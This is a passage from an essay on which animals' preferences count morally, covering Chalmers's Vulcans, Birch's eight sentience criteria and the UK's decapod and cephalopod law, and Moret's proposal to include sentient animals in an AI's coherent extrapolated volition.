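If neither behaviour nor an internal signal is enough to make a preference worth respecting, one popular view is that valenced experience, which feels good or bad, is what does. Peter Singer held that a being has no interests unless it can suffer or enjoy things. The most persuasive example is surgery. We care a great deal about whether a patient feels pain, but if the anaesthetic works, we hardly worry about what happens in the patient's brain when the surgeon cuts. *Defending Sentientism* describes the view that moral status requires good or bad feelings as moving closer to the mainstream in its field. On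 this view, a worm's tendency to seek 20 °C does not matter morally unless the worm feels better there.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, finds this view "near-obviously false". He imagines philosophical Vulcans, named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They see, think and pursue projects such as advancing science, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. Chalmers says it would be monstrous to kill one to save yourself an hour's drive.

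He supports this intuition with an argument about people whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be odd if they stopped mattering entirely when they lost the last trace of feeling. If they matter much less, then people whose feelings are naturally muted would matter less than more emotional people, which he also finds monstrous.

Some philosophers reply that Vulcans could not want anything, because wanting something involves expecting to enjoy it. Chalmers points to Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking", which depend on different brain systems and can occur separately. A Vulcan could want to advance science simply because it judged science important.

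Declan Smithies makes a better objection in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. He and Chalmers both think consciousness is necessary for moral status, so a "zombie", which behaves much like a person but experiences nothing, would have none. Smithies argues that nobody can explain why consciousness is necessary without also denying that it is enough by itself. If he is right, we cannot exclude zombies without excluding Vulcans too. Chalmers can soften his view of zombies a little, because he is much less sure about them than about Vulcans.

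Even if Vulcans matter, satisfying their wishes may not do them any good. *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) suggests that a Vulcan's life may contain nothing that is good or bad in itself, and that this lack may be bad for the Vulcan. We would then have a strong reason to give it feelings if we could. An AI that took this view would care about Vulcans but have no reason to help them with their science.

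Chalmers's argument is also hard to apply to insects. A bee that sees consciously but feels nothing as good or bad would resemble a Vulcan, except that it presumably would not judge any of its goals to be important. If such judgements are why Vulcans matter, the comparison gives no reason to think the bee matters. If being conscious is enough, the bee matters too, but it is unclear what anyone could do for it.

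### Desires without consciousness

Other philosophers doubt that a creature must be conscious to have desires. Peter Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds*, argues that insects and spiders that navigate have beliefs and desires and make plans, in basically the way we do. If a bee has stored the location of some flowers, and uses the same information to fly there when it needs nectar and to find its way home when it doesn't, its behaviour depends on both what it believes and what it wants. A creature whose perceptions only triggered fixed routines would not qualify as having beliefs and desires. Carruthers thinks that insects that do qualify are possible objects of sympathy and moral concern, and he challenges other philosophers to explain on principle why they have no moral claims on us if some "higher" animals do. This does not commit him to saying that insects have such claims, and Mikhalevich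 and Powell (2020) describe his position on the ethics as negative.

The main difficulty is that machines can have this kind of psychology too. A chess program represents the board, aims at checkmate and plans its moves, yet hardly anyone thinks that switching it off mid-game wrongs it. *Sympathy and subjectivity*, also by Carruthers, considers the proposal that satisfying a desire is good and frustrating it is bad, whether or not anyone feels anything, and objects that this requires a kind of realism about value that is very hard to believe. A practical problem is that the bumblebee experiments do not show that bees represent the sugar they are after, so a bee might fail this test for wanting even though Carruthers thinks that some insects pass it.

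In *Ethics without sentience*, François Kammerer questions whether conscious feelings have any special moral importance. By "sentience" he means the capacity for any experience, not just for pleasant and unpleasant ones.

1. The mind consists entirely of physical processes.
2. Conscious experience does not seem physical when we reflect on it. So either it does not exist, or it is quite different from how it seems.
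3. We believe that felt pain is uniquely bad mainly because it seems so when we attend to it.
4. If reflection misleads us about what experience is, we should not trust it about how much experience matters.

He adds that there may be no precise fact about where consciousness begins, since physical processes shade into one another. He argues that a vague boundary is a poor basis for a sharp moral distinction. He compares sentience to the will of God, which people agreed to obey while disagreeing about what it was.

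According to the blog post *The benefits of functionalism for animal welfare* (2022), Kammerer thinks we should consider what animals demonstrably desire and how far those desires go unsatisfied. The post adds that we should also look for abilities such as learning, to rule out mere reflexes, and that we could then stop agonising over whether an animal "has the lights on". Kammerer himself warns against replacing sentience with another property that would again divide animals into those that matter and those that don't.

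The fourth step is the most doubtful. People can be badly wrong about what something is and still right about its value. They knew that water relieved thirst long before they knew what it was made of. The argument also counts against Kammerer's alternative, because much of our confidence that frustrated desires are bad comes from knowing what frustration feels like. The philosopher Leonard Dung has defended the importance of sentience against Kammerer, who maintains his position in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

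Desires are also less observable than the blog post suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that nobody can infer them from behaviour without assumptions about which mistakes an animal makes. An AI that relied on "demonstrable desires" and set aside whether animals feel would still have to decide what the cold-seeking worms without AFD neurons were trying to do.

The table shows how these views would treat three of the animals.

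| What makes a preference count | Rat | Bumblebee | Nematode |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rests on valenced experience | Very probably counts | Unsettled | Very little reason to think so |
| The animal is conscious, with or without valence | Very probably counts | Counts if bees see consciously | Very little reason to think so |
| The animal represents what it wants, consciously or not | Counts in at least some cases | Needs a devaluation test | No sign of it so far |

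Whether unfelt preferences count matters little for how an AI should treat a rat, but a lot for how it should treat a bee. In a similar case, Chalmers imagines having to kill either one conscious chicken or a planet of zombies, who have no conscious experience. He is inclined to think that zombies don't matter, but he would kill the chicken, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken could justify saving a thousand zombies. That seems sensible for zombies who behave like people. But nematodes vastly outnumber rats, so the same reasoning could lead an AI to sacrifice rats to save nematodes, based on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

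## Birch's framework and the British decision on crabs and octopuses

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has developed a way to make decisions about animals such as nematodes without putting a number on the chance that they matter. The method is to sort animals into broad categories according to the evidence and then consider what precautions would be reasonable. He began with the British government's question of whether animal welfare law should cover crabs, octopuses and their relatives.

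### A question from the government

The Animal Welfare Act 2006 protects vertebrates. Ministers can extend it to other animals if scientific evidence satisfies them that those animals can experience pain or suffering. Britain's law on animal experiments has covered the common octopus since 1993 and all other cephalopods, including squid and cuttlefish, since 2012. The chairman of the committee that advised on the 1993 change admitted that the evidence was not conclusive, but thought the octopus should have the benefit of the doubt.

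After Britain left the European Union, the government planned a law recognising animal sentience and had to decide which animals to cover. It commissioned a review of cephalopods and of decapods, an order of about 15,000 species that includes crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and recommended that the law treat both groups as sentient. On 19 November 2021, LSE announced that the government would extend its bill to both groups (*Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings*). The bill became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

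Lord Goldsmith, the animal welfare minister, went further than the review when he said the science was "now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain". Birch and colleagues wrote that nobody could settle the question beyond reasonable doubt, and that severe risks to welfare sometimes justify acting on weaker evidence. The only molluscs they assessed were cephalopods, so they offered no evidence that mussels or snails feel pain.

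### Eight criteria for pain

The 2021 team defined sentience as the capacity for feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, but concentrated on pain and distress because welfare law focuses on them. They started from a list of criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991. One criterion was whether an animal had receptors for opioids, although other chemicals might do the same job in an invertebrate. Another was whether the animal responded to harm much as a human would, which it could satisfy by pulling a limb away. The team's revised list has eight criteria.

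1. **Nociceptors.** The animal has receptors that detect damaging stimuli.
2. **Integrative brain regions.** Parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
3. **Connections.** Nerve pathways link the nociceptors to those regions.
4. **Effects of drugs or natural chemicals.** Painkillers, or chemicals the animal makes itself, change its response to harm in a way that is consistent with a change in pain or distress.
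5. **Motivational trade-offs.** The animal weighs a threat against a reward flexibly enough to suggest a common currency.
6. **Flexible self-protection.** It guards, rubs or tends an injury in a way that suggests it represents where the injury is.
7. **Associative learning.** It learns to link harm with something neutral, or learns a new way to avoid harm. Merely becoming more or less reactive does not count.
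8. **Valuing painkillers.** When injured, it learns to take a painkiller, learns to prefer a place where it can get one, or puts getting one ahead of other needs.

Birch and colleagues stress that none of these criteria proves sentience. They consider the eighth particularly compelling. Nociceptors are weaker evidence, because an animal that feels nothing could easily have them.

The team graded how confident they were that each group of animals met each criterion. "Very high" meant the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" meant it had convinced them although some doubt remained. "Medium" meant they had concerns about the evidence's reliability, and "low" meant there was little evidence. They used "very low" and "no confidence" when the evidence was seriously inadequate or missing. A low grade therefore does not mean that the animals probably fail the criterion. The team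 then counted only the criteria graded high or very high.

| Criteria met | Evidence of sentience | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong | Protect the animals; more research is not urgent |
| 5–6 | Strong | Treat them as sentient in welfare law |
| 3–4 | Substantial | Consider protecting them, for example if the evidence for close relatives is stronger |
| 2 | Some | Do not rule sentience out |
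| 0–1 | Unknown or unlikely | Call it unlikely only if good studies show that the other criteria are absent |

### Scoring the true crabs

True crabs include shore crabs and edible crabs but not hermit crabs. Their grades show how the scheme works.

| Criterion | Confidence | Main evidence in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | High | No clear recordings from nerves, but crabs have relevant genes and insects have nociceptors |
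| Integrative brain regions | Very high | Large brain structures combine information from several senses |
| Connections | Low | Nobody has traced the pathways |
| Drugs or natural chemicals | Very high | Morphine weakened one species' defensive reaction to shock, and an opioid blocker prevented this |
| Trade-offs | Low | Very little |
| Self-protection | Very high | Crabs rubbed a claw injected with formalin and mostly walked on the other one |
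| Learning | High | Crabs shocked in a light chamber were slower to re-enter it a day later than crabs given the same shocks in a dark one |
| Valuing painkillers | Very low | None either way |

Five of the grades are high or very high, so the evidence of sentience is "strong". Hermit crabs and their close relatives met three criteria (nociceptors, integrative brain regions and self-protection), so the evidence for them is "substantial".

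Trade-offs contributed nothing to the verdict on true crabs or hermit crabs, because the team graded that evidence low for true crabs and medium for hermit crabs, and neither grade counts. Hermit crabs would have the same score even if the finding that they accept more shock to keep a better shell were wrong. If Barr and Elwood's 2024 experiment with shore crabs and bright light persuaded the team to raise the grade for true crabs to high, true crabs would meet six criteria, and the evidence would still be "strong".

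The crabs' grade on the drug criterion matters more. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that opioids might relieve pain in crabs or might only make them less responsive. The shore crabs that went limp on morphine fit the second possibility. The team could still be very confident that crabs meet the criterion, because it requires only an effect *consistent* with pain relief. If someone wanted better evidence and lowered the grade to medium, true crabs would have four criteria and "substantial" evidence.

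A simple count also gives the same weight to stronger and weaker criteria. The team decided against numerical weights because they would be partly arbitrary, and called the scheme a rule of thumb. The psychologist Nicola Clayton, who wrote the review's foreword, asked whether some criteria tend to be met together, such as the two that involve painkillers. If they do, meeting both is weaker evidence than meeting two unrelated criteria.

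Octopuses did best, meeting seven criteria, and they have been tested in the kind of painkiller experiment that is missing for crabs. In 2021 Robyn Crook injected octopuses, in four groups of seven or eight, with acetic acid or harmless salt water, and later gave some of them lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. The acid-injected octopuses protected the injured spot and avoided the chamber where they had received the injection. Lidocaine stopped the self-protection and reduced the nerve activity, and the injured octopuses came to prefer the chamber where they had felt its effects. Restless swimming could not explain this preference, because the octopuses had learned where relief came. As with fish, lidocaine might have stopped a signal that the animal never felt, but this is still better evidence of pain than any experiment on crabs has produced.

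The review recommended protecting whole groups, including some members that scored badly. Penaeid shrimps, which people farm in large numbers, met only one criterion, and so did nautiluses. Birch and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the law protects thousands of mammal species on evidence largely from laboratory rats. This argument is fair when an animal scores badly because hardly anyone has studied it. But decapod brains vary more than mammal brains do, so an inference from shore crabs to penaeid shrimps is riskier than one from rats to mice.

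### Flies outscore crabs

In *Can insects feel pain?*, Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) applied the eight criteria to six orders of insects. One of the team explained in *Short research summary* that they had made no major changes to the framework so that their results would be directly comparable with those for decapods and cephalopods.

Adult flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites met six criteria, which counts as "strong evidence for pain". The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* points out that some animals covered by the 2022 Act scored lower. Adults of the other orders met three or four criteria, except beetles, which met fewer.

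Flies could lose one criterion and stay in the same band, because they would still meet five. Brembs's explanation of why courting flies ignore danger, for example, might weaken the evidence that flies make trade-offs. The Act leaves out insects because the government asked only about decapods and cephalopods, not because anyone had found the evidence for insects weaker.

### Candidates and priorities

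In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) extends this approach to other hard cases, including unresponsive patients, fetuses, brain tissue grown in laboratories and AI. He also defines sentience more narrowly than the review does, because he requires valenced experience. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) suggests that decision-makers should stop asking "Is it sentient?" and ask whether it is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither.

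An animal is a sentience candidate if the evidence does two things:

- (a) it implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions that affect the animal;
- (b) it is rich enough for people to identify risks to the animal's welfare and to design and assess precautions.

An animal is an investigation priority if it is not a sentience candidate but further research could plausibly make it one, and if human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

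Much of the framework's practical value comes from clause (b). Researchers know enough about lobsters to compare ways of treating them. Cutting a lobster in half lengthwise takes a competent person no more than ten seconds, while boiling it alive can take minutes. Crabs and lobsters in storage do better in cool, dark conditions. So if there is a realistic possibility that lobsters feel pain, people can act on it. They could not do the same for a newly discovered deep-sea worm whose nervous system suggested sentience but whose needs nobody understood. Moving it to warmer water might help it or torture it, so the sensible response would be to find out more.

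This clause gives the experiments on preferences a second use. They may be poor evidence that an animal feels anything but still good evidence of what would matter to it if it did. For example, shore crabs' use of dark shelters is weak evidence that they are sentient. But if other evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility, their use of shelters is a good reason not to keep them in bright, bare tanks. An AI could use behavioural preferences in the same way, with some care, because animals don't always benefit from reaching what they approach, as when a moth flies into a lamp.

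The same clause limits what we can conclude from the enormous number of nematodes. Ploughing a field kills some worms and creates good conditions for others, and nobody knows whether either change is good or bad from a worm's point of view. An AI that sacrificed rats to help nematodes would be doing definite harm for a benefit it could not identify.

Birch places the main groups of animals as follows.

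| Animals | Category |
|---|---|
| All adult vertebrates, including fish | Sentience candidates |
| Adult octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | Sentience candidates |
| Adult crabs, hermit crabs, lobsters, crayfish and some shrimps | Sentience candidates |
| Adult insects | Sentience candidates |
| Penaeid shrimps and their close relatives | Investigation priorities |
| Insect larvae, spiders, snails and slugs, nematodes | Investigation priorities |

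These categories do not match the 2022 Act, which covers penaeid shrimps but not adult bees. They also do not rank the animals within them. Rats and flies are both candidates, although the evidence for rats is far stronger, so an AI could not decide from the categories alone what to do when helping one would harm the other.

### Choosing precautions

Three principles connect the categories to action.

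1. People should not cause gratuitous suffering, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if the precautions against it are less than proportionate.
2. It is reckless or negligent to make decisions that risk suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate. People will reasonably disagree about the answer, but they should reach a decision and not put it off indefinitely.
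3. Those decisions should come from informed, democratic and inclusive processes, and people should revisit them from time to time and when important new evidence appears.

One such process is a citizens' panel, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then debate what to do. Scientists can advise on whether lobsters are sentience candidates, but they have no special authority on how much extra work restaurants should do to spare a lobster possible pain. Birch proposes that panels assess each possible precaution with four "PARC tests". The table shows how a panel might apply them to a rule that cooks must stun lobsters before boiling them.

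| Test | Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility in principle | Does the rule conflict with a value that should not be overridden? | No, cooks have no right to boil animals alive |
| Adequacy | Would it reduce the risk enough? | Perhaps not, because stunning weakens the nervous system's response to boiling water without abolishing it |
| Reasonable necessity | Does it demand more than the risk requires? | No, if suitable equipment is affordable |
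| Consistency | Does it fit how we treat similar risks? | Yes, we expect people to stun many other animals before killing them |

A panel that doubted stunning was adequate might prefer to require cooks to kill lobsters by a faster method. A ban on eating lobsters would reduce the risk further, but it would probably fail the test of reasonable necessity if a quick death were possible.

Birch offers his own proposals for panels to discuss. He thinks it would be proportionate to ban octopus farming, and to ban killing methods that needlessly prolong suffering, such as boiling without stunning. He would also require insect farms to have a licence and follow a code of good practice. The licensing proposal covers investigation priorities as well as candidates, so it would include larvae, the stage at which insect farmers kill many of their animals.

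The obvious weakness is that the animals have no seat on the panel. If its members like cheap lobster, they may decide that almost every precaution costs too much. The second principle would still require them to consider the lobsters, but not to reach any particular decision. Arbital's case for limiting the extrapolation base to humans has a similar weakness, because it relies on people who care about animals to speak for them.

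### More than pain

The précis drew 21 commentaries in 2026. Birch does not seem to have published a response yet, so his earlier writing is the best guide to how he might answer.

Lane and Clayton (2026), in *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, object that Birch identifies candidates mainly through criteria for pain. An octopus in a bare tank may have no injuries and still have a poor life. Lane and Clayton would keep the eight criteria for deciding whether an animal has a welfare to protect, but would use a framework that Birch, Clayton and a colleague published in 2020 to find out what that welfare consists of. The framework describes an animal's experience along five dimensions, such as how rich its perception is and how well it connects experiences over time. Such a profile could show where captivity makes a particular species' life worse, and they want legal standards of care based on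 it.

Birch already accepts Lane and Clayton's main point. In one of his proposals, he says that sentience is not the same as pain, and that sophisticated learning, attention, working memory or planning can also make an animal a sentience candidate. They disagree mostly about what should happen next. Lane and Clayton are right that a law concerned only with injury and slaughter would miss a great deal, especially for octopuses, which can live for months in captivity before anyone kills them. But applying their five dimensions takes much more evidence than applying the criteria, and for most invertebrates that evidence doesn't exist.

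### Are the criteria too easy to meet?

Other critics doubt that the criteria show what they are meant to show. Brembs expects neurobiologists to explain the behavioural ones away as they trace the circuits behind them. Learning without the brain raises a similar doubt. In 1981 Dunn and Barnes reported that shore crabs with their brains disconnected could learn to hold up a leg to avoid shocks. Birch and colleagues agree that this result would count against the learning criterion if it were reliable, but they reject it for two reasons. Dunn and Barnes left out 40% of their data, and the effect was not significant when they included all of it. They also ran separate tests on twenty different minutes of the experiment, and only four gave a significant result. The doubt remains, however, because Grau's rats learned much the same thing with their spinal cords cut. True crabs remembered for a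 day which chamber to avoid, which is better evidence than the criterion requires.

The worm *C. elegans* is a harder test. Its fructose circuit combines danger signals with smells and uses tyramine to adjust the response, so a generous scorer could say the worm meets the first four criteria. That would count as "substantial" evidence of sentience, the same rating as for hermit crabs.

Birch and colleagues argue that the criteria separate clear cases, because laboratory rats would meet all eight and jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any. They also argue that applying the criteria requires judgement. For example, they refuse to credit stressed crayfish with a trade-off for avoiding light, because the worm shows that a simple change in sensitivity could produce the same behaviour. Both defences are reasonable, but the second means that the total is less objective than it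 looks. A strict scorer and a generous one could read words such as "brain region" and "consistent with" differently enough to put the same animal two bands apart.

### Assuming that every animal is conscious

The philosopher Kristin Andrews draws a more radical conclusion. In 2022 she published a commentary on Crump and colleagues' version of the framework, called *Does the sentience framework imply all animals are sentient?* Her argument, which she has developed since, is roughly as follows.

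1. Researchers can find markers of consciousness even in *C. elegans*, which many people assume is not conscious.
2. They must therefore accept that the worm is conscious, reject those particular markers, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious.
3. To know which markers to trust, they would need a well-supported theory of consciousness, and they do not have one.
4. They should therefore stop using markers for this purpose, assume that all animals are conscious, and study how their consciousness differs.

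Andrews offers this as a working assumption for science. She thinks it would lead researchers to study consciousness in simple animals, where they might progress faster towards a theory. The third step is the strongest, because nobody can independently check the markers in animals that cannot report what they feel.

The fourth step is less convincing. If researchers cannot tell which animals are conscious, they could leave the question open, and they can study the worm's nervous system without assuming anything about its experience. The assumption would also cover sponges, which are animals without neurons. Even if the assumption is useful in science, it would not settle how to treat a nematode. A conscious animal might feel nothing as good or bad, and even if it did feel some things that way, we would still need to know what helps or harms it. Birch's clause (b) requires that information,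 so someone could adopt Andrews's assumption in the laboratory and Birch's categories in law.

### Is the threshold too low?

Sceptics, by contrast, object that the evidence for pain in invertebrates is too weak. The biologist Edgar Walters titled his 2022 commentary *Strong inferences about pain in invertebrates require stronger evidence*. If the evidence for crabs is as weak as some biologists think, a standard that requires only a "realistic possibility" of pain may seem to cover almost any animal.

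Birch can reply that calling an animal a candidate means taking seriously the risk that it feels pain, not claiming that it does. People often take a risk seriously when its odds are well below even. He uses the case of Kate Bainbridge to illustrate the harm of wrongly assuming that someone feels nothing. At 26, she had a brain inflammation that left her unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed that she was unconscious and did not explain her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening and painful her treatment had been.

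The case shows that people can be confident that a patient feels nothing and be badly wrong, but it is a weaker guide to insects than to patients. Bainbridge had a human brain and had been conscious a few months before, so there was always good reason to think she might feel something. The reasons for thinking a fly might feel pain rest on much weaker comparisons.

The words "that it would be irresponsible to ignore" also make the definition partly moral. Two people who agree on all the evidence about shrimps could still disagree about whether shrimps are candidates. Birch hopes to reduce such disputes through what he calls a "meta-consensus", in which scientists who disagree about sentience agree on which views are reasonable. Daniel West's 2026 commentary, *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, considers what to do if they don't agree on that.

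If the threshold for candidacy is low, most of the difficulty lies in deciding which precautions are proportionate. Almost everything people do affects adult insects, including farming, driving and turning on outdoor lights. Panels would have a huge task considering precautions for all of these activities, and might well decide that very few are worthwhile. Sceptics could probably accept that result more easily than they accept calling insects candidates. But it also means that calling an animal a candidate may change little in practice, as has been the case for decapods in Britain since 2022.

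### The law since 2022

The Sentience Act set up the Animal Sentience Committee but did not ban any way of treating crabs. Hayman (2025) writes in *Submission of Animal Sentience Committee reports* that the committee exists "to furnish accountability to Parliament". It reports on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy. Ministers have to respond but do not have to change the policy.

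The review's main recommendation was to bring decapods and cephalopods under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it a crime to cause unnecessary suffering. Parliament has not done so, and Crustacean Compassion's 2026 campaign, *Join the #PodSquad*, is still calling for it. Decapods also remain outside the law on animal experiments, according to PETA UK's *Tell the Government to Close the Loophole*, although that law has covered octopuses for more than 30 years.

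Most of the change has concerned how people kill these animals. Regulations from 2015 in England and 2014 in Wales already forbid causing avoidable pain when killing an animal, including an invertebrate. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) describes the argument of a charity, the Animal Law Foundation, that these regulations already make it illegal to boil lobsters alive. The charity argues that lobsters can suffer, as the Sentience Act recognises, and that this suffering is avoidable because boiling takes minutes to kill them and much quicker methods exist.

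Both governments have largely accepted this. In December 2025 the UK government's *Animal welfare strategy for England* promised guidance on lawful ways to kill decapods, including a statement that live boiling is not acceptable. The guidance would clarify existing law without adding a ban. The shellfish industry had been waiting for such guidance. In January the Shellfish Association of Great Britain said the regulations seemed to apply to its members but the government had never explained what they required (SAGB, 2026). In March the Animal Sentience Committee's *Animal welfare strategy for England 2025* (2026) welcomed the strategy and said the committee would consider the proposals as they developed.

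Neve reports in *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive* that the Welsh Government has since told the Animal Law Foundation that it does not consider boiling animals alive an acceptable method of slaughter. An expert committee is also preparing an opinion on decapod welfare throughout the British supply chain, from capture onwards. This is close to what Birch's second principle requires, though governments and experts are making the decisions and no citizens' panel has taken part.

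Insects also have some legal protection, mostly by accident. English rules on killing apply to any animal that other rules do not cover, and a 2006 order on transport forbids causing injury or unnecessary suffering to "cold-blooded invertebrate animals". Birch and colleagues point out that nobody knows which ways of killing invertebrates cause avoidable pain, so these rules are hard to apply to a cricket farm. Norway has deliberately gone further for honey bees, which its Animal Welfare Act of 2009 lists alongside vertebrates, decapods, squid and octopuses.

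## What extrapolation could mean for a rat, a bee and a worm

Birch's framework helps people decide how to avoid harming animals that might be sentient. An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would go further and shape the world to suit idealized wishes. Yudkowsky would idealize only the wishes of living humans, but the philosophy researcher Adrià Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that the extrapolation base should include animals themselves.

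### Moret's proposal

Moret calls his alternative Sentientist CEV. The AI would do what all sentient beings would agree they want if they had thought for much longer, in better circumstances.

1. The designers must decide whose wishes the AI will idealize. They cannot leave this to the AI, because the values it starts with will affect what it does.
2. Every sentient being has goals simply because it is sentient. At the least, it wants pleasant experiences and wants to be free of unpleasant ones.
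3. An AI could idealize these goals as it would idealize human ones. It would build a detailed model of each mind, give the model more knowledge and more time to think, and find out what the model then wanted. The squirrel itself would stay as it was.
4. Leaving a being out could harm it, and some chance of harm is worse than none. So any non-negligible chance that a being is sentient is enough to include it.

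Moret compares CEV with a version that idealizes only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Idealized men might care about women as much as about themselves, but hardly anyone would accept the risk that they wouldn't. Moret thinks animals face a greater risk, because people care more about those who resemble them, and people already cause immense suffering on factory farms for the pleasure of eating meat. He worries most about suffering on an astronomical scale. Idealized humans might want to spread wild nature to other planets, for example, or to run simulations detailed enough to contain suffering animals. Under his proposal, such creatures would join the base as soon as they existed, and their wish not to suffer would count directly.

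They would not count any earlier, because if the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of very easily pleased digital minds and satisfy those.

The second step gives each animal only a minimal goal. A crab in pain presumably wants the pain to stop, but we can't tell from this whether it also wants a better shell. The step also applies only to animals with valenced experience, which is what Moret means by sentience. It would give no goals to a bee that saw consciously but felt nothing as good or bad, even if the bee represented the sugar it was flying to.

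Moret concedes that we have no idea what a squirrel's idealized wishes would be, and that they might be weird. He would include squirrels anyway, because he thinks leaving them out is more dangerous.

### Yudkowsky's reasons for leaving animals out

On Arbital in 2016, Yudkowsky gave his reasons for including only humans in the extrapolation base. One is that idealized humans would correct a mistaken exclusion of mammals, whereas a mistaken inclusion could be permanent. Moret replies that we don't need to be sure that mammals matter before we protect them from harm, and that idealized humans might not correct a mistaken exclusion.

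Another part of the Arbital page supports Moret. In it, Yudkowsky considers what to do if nine in ten people are still selfish after idealization and would accept a world where people could create artificial people and hurt them. He suggests letting the idealized wishes of the project's contributors veto the result. The AI would then try again without the people who would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. If idealized humans might be this cruel to artificial people, we can't be confident that they would protect mice, and the veto would help mice only if the contributors cared about them.

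Yudkowsky also fears that animals could outvote us and choose a world where the animals living today become "God-Emperors" who rule over other, suffering animals. Moret discusses a related worry about predators, many of which want to hunt. He replies that their victims would be in the base too. A wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest wish any being can have, so the victims' wishes would weigh very heavily against any plan that made huge numbers of them suffer.

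This reply is convincing for astronomical suffering but less so for ordinary predation. Stopping foxes from hunting would spare rabbits but starve the foxes, so their wishes conflict. CEV acts where wishes agree. In Yudkowsky's 2004 account, it takes less agreement to prevent a narrow range of outcomes than to steer the world towards such a range. Animals' wishes might therefore agree enough to prevent a catastrophe even if they conflict over predation.

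Moret answers Yudkowsky's appeal to fairness among people by saying that leaving out animals is unfair to the animals. He points out that Yudkowsky includes young children and people who have never heard of AI, although they have no say over the project either. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for including them is that they will live in the future that the AI creates, which is just as true of many animals. Yudkowsky also has reasons that apply only to humans, for example that the relatives of anyone left out might take offence.

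Yudkowsky adds that "all living humans" is a simple boundary. Moret objects that simplicity doesn't make a proposal morally better, since idealizing one person's wishes would be simpler still. But Yudkowsky values the simple boundary mainly because people who disagree about almost everything else could accept it in advance, instead of fighting over who controls the AI. They would not accept idealizing only one person's wishes, and they might not accept including "every sentient being", because they would first have to agree on which beings are sentient.

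Moret claims that there are strong reasons for including animals, but he accepts that other reasons might outweigh them, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should put his proposal into practice. People who strongly prefer the human-only version might react so badly that animals ended up worse off. There could also be accidents, such as a programming error that reversed the AI's goal and made it pursue the opposite of what every sentient being wanted.

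### Where to stop, and how much each animal counts

When Moret discussed the paper online, one reader objected that it needed a lower cutoff and a set of weights. The reader put the number of ants at about 20 quadrillion, or around 2.5 million per human. If an ant counted as much as a person, human wishes would hardly affect the result. If it counted for less, Moret would have to say how much less, and whether the weight depended on body mass, the number of connections in the brain or something else.

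Moret replied with a passage he had left out of the published paper. In it, he multiplies the probability that a being has morally relevant interests by how strong those interests would be if it had them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that ants are sentient, and that a sentient ant's interests would be a thousandth as strong as a person's. Each ant would then count for one hundred-thousandth of a person, but 2.5 million ants would still outweigh the person by 25 to 1. Humans would outweigh ants only if each ant counted for less than one 2.5-millionth of a person, and no experiment on insects comes close to establishing whether that is so.

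He also argued that the AI would look for the outcome that best reconciled everyone's idealized wishes, so it would let humanity die out only if it found no way to respect more human wishes. He thought this unlikely but not impossible, and said the reader's comments had made him less confident that anyone should carry out the proposal.

The cutoff is also vague, because Moret gives no number for a "non-negligible" chance. Nematodes would probably qualify, although Birch classes them only as an investigation priority, partly because we don't know what helps or harms them. Moret would rely on the AI's idealized model of the worm to find out. Whether the model could reveal this depends on what idealizing does to a mind like a worm's.

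When an AI idealizes a person's preferences, it corrects false expectations, makes conflicting preferences consistent, and adds powers of reflection. These three operations are easy to confuse, but they require an animal to have very different mental capacities.

### Correcting false expectations

When Fred asks for the wrong box, an AI can correct his expectation in its model of him by changing his belief about where the diamond is, without changing his wish to have it.

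An AI could do the same for a rat. A rat pressing a disconnected lever seems to expect a pellet. In the AI's model, a rat that learns the lever no longer works will stop pressing and go wherever the pellets are. A rat can also be wrong about how good a food is, for example if illness has made the food taste bad to it but it hasn't tasted any since. The AI can correct that expectation too. In both cases, it could check its model by letting some real rats find out the truth and watching what they do. However, a rat that presses purely out of habit has no expectation to correct, so the AI would need other evidence, such as the rat's refusal to eat the pellets, to work out that the rat doesn't want them.

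Suppose a bee has learned, as in the bumblebee experiment, that pink feeders hold 40% sucrose and yellow ones hold 10%. Overnight, someone swaps the contents, and in the morning she flies to a pink feeder. An AI could work out her corrected preference as follows.

1. Start with what the bee has learned, that pink means 40% and yellow means 10%.
2. Replace this with the truth, that pink now means 10% and yellow means 40%.
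3. Leave everything else alone, including how much she likes sweetness and how strongly she avoids heat.
4. Predict where she would fly, which is to yellow.

The AI could test this prediction by letting other bees sample both colours and seeing where they went on later trips. If the yellow feeders were also hot, the AI would need to know how much heat this bee accepts for that much extra sugar, since bees differ a lot in how they react to heat.

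The AI can act on what the bee would choose after a few more visits to the feeder, even if we don't know whether bees represent sugar. If she has only come to value the colour pink, she has no false belief about what is in the feeder, but there is still a fact about what she would choose after those visits.

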